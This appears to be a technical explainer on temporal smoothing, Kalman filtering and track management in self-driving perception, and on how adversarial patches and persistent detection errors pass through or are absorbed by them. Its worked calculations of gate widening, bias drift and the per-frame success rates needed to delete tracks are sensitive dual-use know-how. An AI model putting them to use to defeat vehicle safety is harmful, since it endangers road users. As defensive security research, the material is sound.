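# Temporal smoothing and Kalman filtering as protection against perception errors in self-driving cars

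## From a camera frame to a steering command

A self-driving car detects other road users, traffic signs and lane markings with neural networks, programs that learn to recognise objects from large numbers of labelled images. These networks usually process camera images one at a time, and they sometimes miss a pedestrian or mistake a shadow for a vehicle. The car does not normally steer or brake based on a single image. Its software combines the results from many successive images, which is called temporal smoothing. A common tool for this is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts an object's state (for instance its position and speed) and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. Engineers introduced such filters to deal with ordinary sensor noise, but errors that someone causes on purpose must also pass through them before they can affect the car's controls.

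### The stages of the pipeline

Most published research on the subject assumes a modular design, in which each program handles one task and passes its result to the next. The usual examples are the open-source systems Autoware, originally developed by Japan's TIER IV, and Apollo, from China's Baidu. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes Autoware as a chain of perception, planning, control and the vehicle itself, whose position, heading and velocity go back to perception.

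Suppose a car follows another along a city street at 35 mph (15.6 metres per second), and its front camera records 30 frames a second. The car travels about half a metre between frames. Each frame goes first to the detector, the neural network that finds and labels objects in a single frame. It outputs a list of objects, each with a box, a label such as "car" or "stop sign" and a confidence score. The list contains no speeds, because a single image doesn't show motion, and it doesn't link the car in this frame to the same car in the previous one. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (Jung, Paek and Kong, 2025) compares Autoware and Apollo, and describes how both have separate detection algorithms for radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses).

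The tracker links detections across frames. For each object it follows, it keeps a track, which is a running record of the object's estimated position, velocity and label. It predicts where each tracked object should be in the current frame and looks for a detection nearby, a matching step called association. A detection can match a track only if it lies within a set distance of the prediction, called the gate. A detection that matches no track may start a new one, and a track with no matching detection continues for a while on prediction alone. The tracker counts consecutive frames to decide when to start a track and how long to continue one without a detection.

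In the next stage, state estimation, the Kalman filter compares the measurement with its own prediction and adds only a fraction of the difference to its estimate. The difference is called the innovation, and the fraction is called the gain. The filter also estimates velocity from the history of positions. The prediction stage then extends each track into the near future. A separate localization module estimates where the car itself is from satellite positioning, motion sensors and LiDAR. According to Jung and colleagues, both platforms also use variants of the Kalman filter to merge these sources.

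Planning turns all this into a trajectory, the path and speed the car should follow. Autoware computes a lane-driving plan and a parking plan in parallel, then activates one, whereas Apollo first selects one scenario and plans only for that. Finally, control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. For throttle and brake, both platforms offer a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which calculates each command from the current deviation, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

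Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Dataflow Accelerator Architecture for Autonomous Machine Computing*, trace the same chain backwards in a car they built to drive without a human in limited conditions. Control requires a path, and planning that path requires the car's position and the expected motion of everything around it. Predicting that motion requires each object's past trajectory, which comes from tracking. In such a design, a detection affects the planned path only through a track.

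The stages do not all run at the same speed. In the car that Liu and colleagues describe, camera perception ran at 30 frames a second, LiDAR perception at 10, and planning and control produced 10 commands a second. Three camera frames arrived for each command, and at 35 mph the car would cover about 1.6 metres between commands. The planner used the latest result and dropped older ones. This does not smooth out errors, because the latest result may be wrong, so the protection has to come from the track. Real systems can also run more slowly than their sensors. *ADPerf* (2025) reports an average of 128.1 milliseconds for Autoware's LiDAR-based detection pipeline in simulation, or 7.8 frames a second, with 6.8% of LiDAR frames lost. Slower processing delays any rule that counts frames. At 35 mph, a car travels 2.6 metres while waiting for five frames at 30 frames a second, and 10 metres at 7.8.

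Some newer systems replace most of these stages with one trained network that turns sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists nine open-source driving agents, published between 2019 and 2023, whose main networks output such paths or commands.

### Four kinds of detection error

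A detector can miss an object, report one that is not there, put an object in the wrong place or give it the wrong label. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) includes all four errors in its survey of how attacks on sensors propagate through a vehicle. The distinction matters because a different safeguard applies to each kind of error.

If the detector misses the car ahead for one frame, the tracker moves the car's existing track forward to its predicted position, and the planner still receives a car in roughly the right place. Zhang and colleagues point out that because tracking tolerates occasional misses, attacks that remove objects have to succeed over many consecutive frames. Tracking can't fill in for a missed detection when a pedestrian first steps out from behind a parked van, because the pedestrian has no track yet. A missed frame at that moment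 delays the car's response.

A false detection has no existing track to carry forward. If the detector labels a roadside poster "pedestrian" in only one frame, the tracker does not create a track, because it requires further detections in the same place. A second sensor may also help, because LiDAR will find no person-shaped object there.

Displacement is less obvious. If the box around the car ahead shifts sideways by one metre, the frame counts do not reveal the error, because a detection has still arrived. The safeguard is the filter itself. A one-metre shift in a thirtieth of a second implies a sideways speed of 30 metres per second, about 67 mph, which no car following a lane could reach. If the shifted box falls outside the gate, the tracker treats the frame as a miss, and if it falls inside, the gain limits how far the estimate moves. A series of small shifts in one direction is harder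 to handle, since each can fall within the gate.

A filter that estimates only position and speed cannot correct a wrong label, because the error doesn't change the object's measured position. The effect depends on how the tracker uses labels. Apollo and Autoware both use different tracker settings for different types of object, and both penalise a match between a detection and a track of another type. If a car is labelled as a motorcycle for one frame, the tracker can therefore register a missed car and a false motorcycle, and its frame-count thresholds filter out both. Zhang and colleagues tested a longer error on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, by switching a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker opened a new track for the supposed motorcycle and discarded the car's track along with its history, and the new track was too short for the predictor to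 forecast any motion. They present this as a proof of concept, and whether it works elsewhere depends on the tracker and predictor.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an object or image, chosen to make a neural network err. In digital experiments, the change may be pixel differences too small for a person to notice. On the road, it is usually a printed pattern on a sign, a vehicle, clothing or the road surface. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it detect an object that is not there. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) lists further properties an attacker may want: the pattern should work on many images, produce a particular false label, cover only a small area, escape notice and work on networks other than the one used to design it.

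The effect of such an error on the later stages of the pipeline depends mainly on how the error behaves over time. An ordinary error often comes from a chance combination of light, angle and blur, and may be gone in the next frame (a single-frame error). A printed pattern stays in place, so the camera records it repeatedly. If the pattern works from most of the distances and angles that the car passes through, it causes a persistent error, which recurs over many frames in the same direction. A pattern may not work this consistently because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the attacker prepares it in advance, while the camera's view of it changes continuously as the car moves.

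### Fooling the detector and changing what the car does

Researchers can measure an attack's success in two ways. The component-level success rate is the share of frames in which the attack fools the detector when it is tested on its own. System-level success means that the attack changes what the whole vehicle does, such as making it run a stop sign. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 53 papers in *SoK* and identified the general lack of system-level evaluation as an especially critical gap. They explained that a network's error may have no consequence because the object is still too far away to matter for emergency braking, or because tracking makes up for the error.

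In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs carrying published hiding attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance range. In a driving simulator, they then randomly removed stop-sign detections to match those rates and passed the rest to a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard controllers. The five combinations of attack and detector had overall component-level success rates between 5.2% and 71.2%, but the simulated car never ran the stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

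The distance at which the attacks succeeded explains the result, but an average over all distances does not show that distance. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. One attack hid the sign well at long range, but the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. By the time the car had to brake, the system was already tracking the sign, and the few remaining misses were not enough to delete the track.

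Within each range of distance, the simulator decided at random, frame by frame, whether to drop the detection. Misses on a real road may cluster, for instance while the sun strikes the sign at a certain angle, and many consecutive misses will remove a track. The result is therefore strong evidence about scattered errors but weaker evidence about clustered ones. The protection also has limits. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks for the distances at which the car still had time to brake, the share of runs with a violation rose by around 70 percentage points on average.

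Those detectors are now several generations old, but the gap has not closed. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the same finding as a reason to test attacks on actual hardware and in a closed loop, where the car's actions change what its sensors record next. *AD$^2$* (2026) calls open-loop tests, in which the system processes a fixed recording, insufficient for judging a driving system. Recent closed-loop simulations also suggest that the gap persists. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues put a pattern resembling a stop sign on one pedestrian's shirt, and it did not stop the car in any of ten runs. Two pedestrians who each wore half of the pattern and walked along with the car stopped it in up to half of the runs, but the same pair standing still never did. Wong and colleagues found that their patterns could bend a network's intended path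 while the steering command hardly changed, because fixed rules and the controller overrode the network. However, their attacks that aimed to stop the car succeeded against all three agents they tested.

### How errors propagate

Zhang and colleagues have tried to describe systematically how errors lead to effects. They reviewed 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones, and for each attack they drew a graph that runs from the physical manipulation through errors in successive modules to a consequence such as a collision. They rated each error on properties including precision (how exactly the attacker controls it) and continuity (whether it affects one frame, several frames or every frame). An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames can reach at most a medium rating for continuity. Tracking may then raise the rating to high, because it keeps a false object through the frames in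 which the attack fails, just as it keeps a real car through a missed frame.

Experts drew the graphs by hand, and the graphs show which paths are possible but not how probable each one is. They also cover only modular systems, not single-network ones. Still, the survey gives good reason to distrust tests on simplified pipelines. Apollo, for example, smooths trajectories before prediction and may skip prediction for an object that barely moves, which would defeat a published attack that relies on making a parked car appear to move. Researchers had evaluated only 4 of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system that combines several sensors.

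Whether the later stages absorb rare, unrelated errors is a separate question from whether they absorb errors that an adversary has made persistent. Zhang and colleagues conclude in general terms that Kalman filters and tracking correct transient faults, while sustained errors lead to repeated wrong decisions. They also argue that tracking and prediction can make an error worse. The tracker may assign a track and a velocity to a false car at medium distance, too far away to cause hard braking by itself, and the prediction stage may then place that car directly in the vehicle's path. The attacker would need precise control over the false car's position across many frames to do this.

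## How a Kalman filter treats one bad measurement

Two settings that engineers choose, together with the uncertainty of the current estimate, determine a Kalman filter's gain. From these values, engineers can calculate how far a single bad detection moves a track, how quickly the error fades, and what happens if the next detections are wrong in the same way.

### The predict and update steps

Consider only the sideways position *p* of a car ahead and its sideways velocity *v*. Many trackers use a constant-velocity model, in which an object keeps its velocity from one frame to the next. The filter first predicts the new state from the old estimate:

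$$\hat{p}^- = \hat{p} + \hat{v}\,\Delta t, \qquad \hat{v}^- = \hat{v}$$

A hat marks an estimate, a raised minus sign marks a value that the filter predicts before the new measurement arrives, and Δt is the time between frames. The filter also predicts how uncertain these values are:

$$P_{pp}^- = P_{pp} + 2\Delta t\,P_{pv} + \Delta t^2 P_{vv} + Q_p$$

$$P_{pv}^- = P_{pv} + \Delta t\,P_{vv}, \qquad P_{vv}^- = P_{vv} + Q_v$$

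P<sub>pp</sub> is the variance of the position estimate, which is the square of its typical error, and P<sub>vv</sub> is the variance of the velocity estimate. P<sub>pv</sub> is their covariance, which is positive when the two errors tend to have the same sign. Q<sub>p</sub> and Q<sub>v</sub> are the process noise. They raise the uncertainty at every step because real cars steer and brake rather than moving at constant velocity.

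Then the detector supplies a measured position *z*, and the filter corrects its prediction:

$$y = z - \hat{p}^-, \qquad S = P_{pp}^- + R, \qquad K_p = \frac{P_{pp}^-}{S}, \qquad K_v = \frac{P_{pv}^-}{S}$$

$$\hat{p} = \hat{p}^- + K_p\,y, \qquad \hat{v} = \hat{v}^- + K_v\,y$$

Here *y* is the innovation and R is the measurement noise, the variance of the detector's position error. S is the variance that the innovation should have if the model is right. K<sub>p</sub> is the gain for position and K<sub>v</sub> the gain for velocity. Finally, the filter lowers its uncertainty to account for the new information:

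$$P_{pp} = (1-K_p)P_{pp}^-, \qquad P_{pv} = (1-K_p)P_{pv}^-, \qquad P_{vv} = P_{vv}^- - K_v P_{pv}^-$$

The detector in this example doesn't measure velocity, so the filter infers it through the covariance. If a car appears further left than predicted, it was probably moving left faster than the filter had estimated. *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (2026) works through the same case for a robot on a straight line. Trackers for driving apply the same equations in matrix form to more quantities. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) tests one such tracker on recorded drives. The tracker estimates ten quantities for each object: the position, size and velocity of its box in three dimensions, and its heading. The paper's LiDAR detector measures nine of these, including horizontal velocity, which it obtains by combining several scans.

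### How the noise settings determine the gain

If the measurement noise is large compared with the uncertainty of the prediction, the gain is close to 0 and the filter mostly keeps its prediction. As the measurement noise gets smaller, the gain approaches 1 and the estimate jumps to each new detection. More process noise also raises the gain, because it makes every prediction less certain.

The robot in *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* reports its position every half second, with a process noise of 0.01 for both position and velocity and a measurement noise of 0.04. The position gain settles at about 0.58. Quadrupling the measurement noise alone lowers it to 0.43, and increasing the process noise alone tenfold raises it to 0.85. The standard filter computes variance and gain without using the measured values, so a strange measurement does not lower the gain.

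The gate has to stop such measurements instead. To apply it, the tracker divides the squared innovation by its variance:

$$d^2 = \frac{y^2}{S}$$

If the model is right, this normalised squared innovation follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. It stays below 3.84 in 95% of cases and below 6.63 in 99%, and either value can serve as the limit. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses the square root of this quantity, the Mahalanobis distance, to decide which detections are outliers, and reports better tracking than with a measure of box overlap. Even when nothing is wrong, a 95% gate at 30 frames a second discards about three correct detections of each object every two seconds.

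### One detection, displaced by a metre

Suppose the predicted sideways position of the car ahead has a variance of 0.04 m² (a typical error of 20 cm), and the measurement noise has a variance of 0.16 m² (40 cm). The innovation then has a variance of 0.20 m², and the gain is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2. If the detector places the car one metre too far to the left and the detection passes the gate, the estimate moves 0.2 m to the left.

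The normalised squared innovation is 1 / 0.20 = 5.0, so a 95% gate rejects the detection and a 99% gate accepts it. The two gates lie 0.88 m and 1.15 m from the prediction. A gate's limit on the normalised squared innovation rises with the number of quantities the tracker checks together. For two quantities, the 95% limit is 5.99, so a tracker that checks forward and sideways position together would accept the same detection if its forward position were exactly as predicted.

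The gain and the gate together limit the damage from one frame. With the 99% gate, the worst detection that still passes lies 1.15 m from the predicted position and moves the estimate 0.23 m. Lowering the measurement noise to 0.04 m² narrows the gate to 0.73 m but raises the gain to 0.5, so the worst accepted detection moves the estimate 0.36 m. The lower noise value is appropriate for a more accurate detector, but it makes the track more vulnerable to errors just inside the gate.

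The bad detection also changes the velocity estimate. If the covariance of position and velocity is 0.1 m²/s, the velocity gain is 0.1 / 0.20 = 0.5 per second, and the one-metre innovation adds 0.5 m/s of false sideways velocity. If the detector then misses the car for a second, the tracker relies on prediction alone, and the track drifts another 0.5 m to the left. The position error grows from 0.2 m to 0.7 m without another bad measurement, an effect that some attacks exploit.

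If correct detections follow immediately instead, the filter recovers well from a single displaced detection. At 30 frames a second, with both gains unchanged, the position is 9 cm off after five correct detections and 3 cm off after ten.

Ordinary detector noise can cause the same kind of drift. In *RobMOT*, Nagy, Hassan and colleagues (2025) found that the boxes around parked cars jitter from one LiDAR frame to the next, and that a tracker treats this as motion. When another vehicle then hid a parked car, the parked car's track drifted away from its real position. They compared detections with the labelled positions in KITTI, a collection of drives recorded in Germany, and found error variances along the two horizontal axes of 0.017 m² and 0.006 m² for the VirConv detector, and 0.039 m² and 0.014 m² for the older SECOND detector.

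Nagy and colleagues then added these variances to S, which has the same effect on the gain as raising R. This improved the tracker's predictions with all five detectors they tried. HOTA, a benchmark score that combines detection and association accuracy, rose by 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points. With one detector, the number of times a track switched to a different object fell from 14 to 1. They assumed equal noise for all objects, although they acknowledge that it can vary with the sensor's viewing angle.

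### The same displacement in every frame

A detector might instead place the car one metre too far to the left in every frame. A simplified calculation holds the position gain at 0.2, ignores velocity and leaves out the gate. The estimate then moves a fifth of the remaining distance towards the false position in each frame, so after *n* frames it has moved 1 − 0.8ⁿ of the full metre. That is 67% after 5 frames and 89% after 10 frames, which take a third of a second at 30 frames a second.

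Including velocity makes the result worse. With a velocity gain of 0.5 per second, the estimate covers 76% of the offset after five frames and has overshot it by the ninth. By then the track also has a false sideways velocity of about 1.7 m/s, and the planner may treat the car as changing lanes.

A gate does not reliably stop this. If the first displaced detection passes a 99% gate, the estimate moves towards it, the next innovation is smaller, and every later detection passes more easily. A 95% gate rejects the first one, but without a measurement the tracker's uncertainty grows and the gate widens. If the velocity estimate has a variance of 1 m²/s² and there is no process noise, the gate rejects five displaced detections in a row, which delays the error by a sixth of a second, and the sixth falls just inside the gate. Process noise would make this happen sooner. By then the position gain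 has risen to 0.39 and the velocity gain to 1.0 per second, so the sixth detection moves the track about twice as far as the first would have.

This assumes that the tracker has not deleted the track or opened a second one at the false position. The gate widens because the Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance. *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) criticises a related effect of this distance, which is that a distant measurement can count as closer than a precise one nearby when uncertainty is large. Some trackers avoid the problem by using a fixed distance as the gate, but a limit wide enough for ordinary errors at long range would let a one-metre shift through immediately.

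The failure stems from the filter's assumptions. In *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering*, Walsh (2025) states that the standard filter assumes independent Gaussian noise with zero mean and known variances. He notes that the filter can perform poorly when the real noise is biased or correlated. Zero mean implies that errors to the left and right balance out in the long run, and independence over time implies that the error in one frame does not help predict the error in the next. If both hold, averaging reduces the error. With a gain of 0.2 and a stationary object, for example, random measurement errors of 40 cm leave an error of only about 13 cm in the estimate. A constant bias violates both assumptions, and averaging does not reduce it.

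The same arithmetic applies to an error that occurs only in some frames. If the detector shifts the car one metre to the left in every fifth frame and is otherwise correct, the estimate is on average 20 cm too far to the left. Lowering the gain makes the track steadier but leaves this average unchanged. The direction of the errors matters as well as their frequency, because shifts that alternate between left and right largely cancel out.

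The filter's own figures don't reveal the bias either. After ten displaced detections in the simplified calculation, the innovation has shrunk to 11 cm, well within the range of ordinary noise. The variance is the same as it would be after ten correct detections, because it doesn't depend on the measured values. Without another source of information, such as a second sensor, a position-only filter cannot distinguish a car that is one metre to the left from a detector that always reports it one metre too far left.

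Li and Velipasalar (2020) applied this reasoning to adversarial perturbations early on, in *Weighted Average Precision*. They argued that engineers designed Kalman filters to tolerate missing frames and occasional inaccurate detections, so perturbations too weak to fool the detector reliably should have only limited effects on what the car perceives. They conceded that strong and consistent perturbations still get through. The calculations above support both claims for displaced boxes, but the effects of a weak perturbation stay limited only if it also lacks a consistent direction.

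Their paper, however, assumes the claim based on earlier work on attacks against trackers, and none of its experiments uses a Kalman filter. Li and Velipasalar tested an alarm for adversarial frames. It runs the detector, YOLOv3, on each video frame and on a copy with fewer colour levels, and compares the two sets of boxes, because adversarial effects often disappear under such changes. When they required the discrepancy to last for three frames, the alarm's accuracy against the strongest attack they used rose from 72.1% to 85.4%. This shows that a persistent discrepancy is a useful warning sign, but it does not measure how much of an error a Kalman filter absorbs.

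### Ignoring outliers or following a swerve

Lowering the gain until a displaced detection hardly matters would also make the filter slow to follow a car that really swerves, because both produce measurements far from the prediction.

If the car ahead swerves to avoid an obstacle with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², its sideways velocity changes by 0.17 m/s between frames at 30 frames a second. The filter keeps up once it corrects its velocity estimate by the same amount each frame. With a velocity gain of 0.5 per second, this requires an innovation of 0.33 m, so the track lags slightly but every detection stays well inside the gate. A stiffer filter, with a position gain of 0.06 and a velocity gain of 0.05 per second, moves the track only 6 cm in response to a single one-metre error. But it would need an innovation of 3.3 m to follow the swerve, and within about a second the car's detections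 would lie outside even the 99% gate. The tracker would then discard correct measurements of the swerving car and continue to predict a path close to the old one.

Some trackers run several motion models at once, for instance one for steady driving and one for turning, and give more weight to the one that fits. In *Towards Accurate State Estimation* (2025), Nagy, Werghi and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind *RobMOT*, explain that many studies still prefer a single fixed model because running several takes much more computing time. They propose a filter that adapts its motion model instead. On KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset, it tracked about as well as a multi-model filter and ran 1.72 times as fast on average. A better motion model eases the trade-off because real manoeuvres then produce smaller innovations, so engineers can use a tighter gate.

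Engineers usually tune the noise settings for a benchmark score, which does not necessarily produce a filter that smooths well. Osterburg and colleagues examined Poly-MOT, a tracker that long led the ranking on nuScenes. Its process noise is set so high and its measurement noise so low that each new detection practically replaces the estimate. Its average velocity error was 1.25 m/s, compared with 0.26 to 0.28 m/s for the other settings they tested. Yet Poly-MOT scored 72.8% on AMOTA, the benchmark's main tracking score, only one point below their best result. AMOTA depends on the distances between object centres and does not include velocity. A tracker with a Kalman filter can therefore rank near the top and still offer hardly any protection against a displaced detection.

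Osterburg and colleagues also tested whether the filters' stated uncertainty matched their real errors. In a consistent filter, 5% of estimates should have errors beyond the 95% limit. When they searched for the process and measurement noise that gave the best AMOTA for each type of object, 93.8% of estimates had errors beyond the limit. When they instead took the measurement noise from the detector's actual errors and searched only for the process noise, the share fell to 24.6%, ranging from 20.4% for cars to 45.1% for buses. AMOTA dropped only slightly, from 73.8% to 73.5%.

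Neither version passed their statistical test, nor did any other filter they examined. The tracker in these experiments matched detections by box overlap, so the wrong variances did not affect the matching directly. If a tracker used those variances to set its gate, a nominal 95% gate would pass some other share of correct detections. The figures of 3.84 and 6.63 in the worked example hold only if the filter's noise settings are accurate.

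### Robust variants

Walsh explains that the standard Kalman filter reacts strongly to outliers because it assumes Gaussian noise. A Gaussian distribution puts only 0.3% of its probability beyond three standard deviations, so the filter treats a very large measurement error as almost impossible and moves its estimate a long way to fit the measurement. Statisticians have worked on this problem since at least the early 1970s. One remedy is to detect outliers and either discard them or raise the noise variance for that update. Another is to model outliers as coming from a separate process. A third is to replace the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed distribution, which gives large errors a higher probability.

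A common choice for the heavy tails is Student's t-distribution, whose parameter ν (the degrees of freedom) is smaller for heavier tails. In effect, the filter replaces the fixed measurement noise R with

$$R_{\text{eff}} = R\,\frac{\nu + r^2/R}{\nu + 1}$$

where *r* is the distance between the measurement and the corrected estimate. Since the two depend on each other, the filter repeats the calculation until the values settle. With ν = 3 and the other numbers of the worked example, the one-metre error moves the estimate 0.11 m instead of 0.20 m. The difference is greater for larger errors. Without a gate, a three-metre error moves the standard filter by 0.6 m and this one by only 5 cm.

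In simulations, such filters handle isolated outliers better than the standard filter does. Walsh compared his heavy-tailed filter with three other robust designs, and all four outperformed the standard filter when outliers were present. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) ran 500 simulations, with outliers, of an object moving at constant velocity in two dimensions. Two filters that weight each measurement followed the true path more closely than the standard filter, and in at least one set of tests they took about as long to run.

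*Fixed-structure Gaussian Mixture Filtering with Robust Measurement Updates under Outliers* (2026) applies the t-distribution only to the measured quantities that contain outliers and keeps a Gaussian for the rest. *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering* (2025) limits the size of the correction and also handles sudden changes in the object's motion, usually in one or two passes per measurement. A filter designed only for outliers may mistake a sudden change, such as a swerve, for a bad measurement.

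Other variants adjust the noise settings while the filter runs. *Easy-Poly* (2025), a tracker for driving, changes the measurement noise according to the size of the innovation and gives more weight to high-confidence detections. *Deep LG-Track* (2025) raises the measurement noise as confidence falls. Using confidence this way helps when wrong detections have low scores, as they often do for distant or half-hidden objects. It could increase the error if an adversarial perturbation produces a wrong box with a high score, because the filter would then follow that box more closely.

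*Variational Robust Kalman Filters* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness and adaptivity as competing aims. A robust filter temporarily raises its noise variances to give a surprising measurement less weight, while an adaptive filter uses the measurements to revise its assumptions about the noise. The paper's filter combines the two approaches and did well in simulations with both outliers and changing noise. At the first surprising measurement, however, it does not yet have enough information to tell an outlier from the start of a real change.

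A heavy-tailed model only briefly delays the effect of a persistent error. If the one-metre displacement repeats in every frame, with ν = 3 and the prediction variance held at 0.04 m², the estimate covers 56% of the offset after five frames, compared with 67% for the standard filter. After ten frames, the figures are 88% and 89%. Each step towards the false position makes the next detection look less like an outlier, until the filter no longer discounts it. An adaptive filter may do even worse, because a constant displacement varies little from frame to frame and can make the detector appear more precise than it is.

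The driving experiments by Osterburg and colleagues and by both of Nagy's teams show that better noise settings improve tracking when working detectors make ordinary errors. None of the experiments included detections that someone had shifted on purpose.

### Position and motion, but not class

All of these filters estimate where an object is and how it moves. The widely used tracker DeepSORT, from *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017), keeps eight numbers for each object: the two coordinates of its bounding box's centre, the box's aspect ratio and height, and the rate at which each of these changes. The object's class is not among them, so the filter doesn't correct a wrong label.

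The class can still influence the filter indirectly. In the tracker of Osterburg and colleagues, the class determines the process and measurement noise settings. If the detector labeled a pedestrian as a car, the filter would use settings meant for a vehicle and smooth the pedestrian's position with the wrong gain. Smoothing the label requires a separate mechanism that compares the detector's classifications over several frames.

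## How many frames it takes to create or delete a track

A Kalman filter can correct a track only with a detection matched to it, so its protection depends on how the tracker matches detections to tracks and how many frames it takes to create or delete a track. The number of frames it takes to delete a track is the basis for a published claim that an attack must fool the detector in over 98% of frames to have any effect.

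### Matching detections to tracks

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes box overlap as the most widely used measure of whether a detection belongs to a track. The tracker divides the area where the detected and predicted boxes overlap by the total area they cover together. The result, called the intersection over union, is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for identical boxes.

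Suppose the car is tracking two vehicles, A and B, and the detector reports two boxes. A's predicted box has an overlap of 0.60 with detection 1 and 0.50 with detection 2. B's predicted box has an overlap of 0.55 with detection 1 and 0.05 with detection 2. A tracker that took the best pair first would match A with detection 1 and B with detection 2, for a total overlap of 0.65. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total overlap. It matches A with detection 2 and B with detection 1, for a total of 1.05.

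The tracker then applies a gate by rejecting pairs whose overlap is below a minimum. The same sideways shift reduces the overlap more for a narrow object than for a wide one. If the detector shifts the box of a car 1.8 metres wide sideways by one metre, the overlap falls to 0.29, which is enough for a minimum of 0.2 but not 0.3. The same shift leaves a pedestrian's box with no overlap.

Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* describes an older LiDAR tracker that combines differences in location, direction, box size and other features into one distance, excludes detection-track pairs that are too far apart, and runs the Hungarian algorithm on the rest. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* matches detections to tracks with a related method and applies limits that depend on the type of object. By default, a car detection may lie up to 2 metres from a car's track, so a one-metre displacement would be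 within that limit, although the tracker also checks the Mahalanobis distance.

### The two counts and their settings

A detection that matches no existing track starts a tentative track. The tracker confirms the track once the detector has found the object in H consecutive frames, where H is the creation count. In the strictest version, used by one tracker published for the robotics framework ROS, a single miss before confirmation deletes the tentative track. The tracker deletes a confirmed track only after D consecutive misses, where D is the deletion count. A single matching detection resets the count of misses to zero.

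For a camera with 30 frames a second, Jia and colleagues give the recommended values as H = 6 frames (0.2 seconds) to create a track and D = 60 frames (2 seconds) to delete one. These values come from a single research tracker, described in *Online Multi-Object Tracking with Dual Matching Attention Networks* (2019), which sets the counts at 0.2 and 2 times the frame rate. The choice was based on the tracker's accuracy score on seven training videos, mostly of pedestrians, and did not take attacks or braking distances into account.

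Real systems tend to use smaller counts, as Jia and colleagues note. Wang and colleagues list H = 4 and D = 6 for Apollo, and H = 3 and D = 5 for Autoware.AI, an earlier generation of Autoware. They also tested H = 4 and D = 40, the values the research rule gives at 20 frames a second.

The projects' own documents confirm these numbers only in part. In an earlier version of the Autoware documentation, the tracker needs three measurements before it treats a track as confident. This agrees with H = 3, though the documentation doesn't state that the measurements must be consecutive. But the tracker keeps a track for 1.0 second without a detection, which is 30 frames from a camera or 10 from a typical LiDAR sensor, rather than 5. The current documentation still lists the one-second lifetime but not the measurement count. According to the code-analysis site CodeScene, a change to the tracker in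 August 2025 gave an object's existence probability a half-life of 0.5 seconds. At that rate, the probability for an undetected object falls to a quarter of its earlier value by the time the tracker deletes the track.

Apollo's documentation mentions a survival time for each type of sensor but gives no values. It says an object stays alive as long as the result from at least one sensor survives. Hiding a car from the camera would therefore not remove its track while LiDAR still detected it.

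Kocamaz, in *DRIVE Labs*, reports even shorter times for a camera tracker made by NVIDIA. By the company's own figures, it starts a track in about 90 milliseconds and removes tracks of objects that have left the scene within 30 to 150 milliseconds, or one to five frames at 30 frames a second.

### If errors in different frames were independent

Suppose the detector reports a false object at a certain spot in 2% of frames, and errors in different frames are independent. The probability of six such errors in a row is 0.02⁶, or about 6 in 100 billion. At 30 frames a second, a false track would appear at that spot about once in 17 years of continuous driving. If three detections in a row were enough to create a track (H = 3), one would appear about once every 70 minutes.

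The same arithmetic applies to misses. The most effective stop-sign attack in the tests by Wang and colleagues had a success rate of 71.2%. If the detector missed the sign at random at that rate, the probability of missing it in all six given frames would be 0.712⁶, or 13%. For 60 given frames, the probability would be about one in a billion.

| Setting | H | D | Chance that a 71.2% miss rate fills D given frames | Success rate needed for an even chance |
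|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research rule at 30 frames a second | 6 | 60 | 1.4 in a billion | 98.9% |
| Research rule at 20 frames a second | 4 | 40 | 1.3 in a million | 98.3% |
| Apollo, as listed | 4 | 6 | 13% | 89.1% |
| Autoware.AI, as listed | 3 | 5 | 18% | 87.1% |

The last column shows the per-frame success rate a perturbation needs to have an even chance of hiding an object in all D given frames. For 60 frames, this rate is the sixtieth root of 0.5, or 98.9%.

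Jia and colleagues calculated their figure of over 98% differently. An attack has to fool the detector in at least 60 consecutive frames to delete the track, which they took to require a success rate above 59/60, or 98.3%. At exactly that rate, the attack fails in one frame out of 60 on average, and one failure is enough to reset the count. The figure is a reasonable rule of thumb, but attacks with lower success rates can still work. If errors are independent, an attack with a 98.3% success rate would hide the object for any given 60 consecutive frames 36% of the time. The figure depends entirely on D, the number of consecutive missed frames needed to delete a track. For D = 6, the same reasoning gives 5/6, or 83%.

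Both calculations also consider only one window of frames, but an attacker may have many. With a miss rate of 71.2%, the chance of six consecutive misses somewhere within one second is 75%. Even 60 consecutive misses become likely if the exposure is long enough. A car passes a stop sign in a few seconds, but it may follow a truck for several minutes. A pattern on the back of the truck that fooled the detector in 95% of frames would produce 60 consecutive misses after 14 seconds on average.

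An object can also lose its track before the deletion count runs out. Jia and colleagues found that attacks that only hid the object separated it from its track in up to about 25% of cases, even when they lasted fewer than D frames. If the car changed direction while the object was hidden, the object could reappear too far from its predicted position to match.

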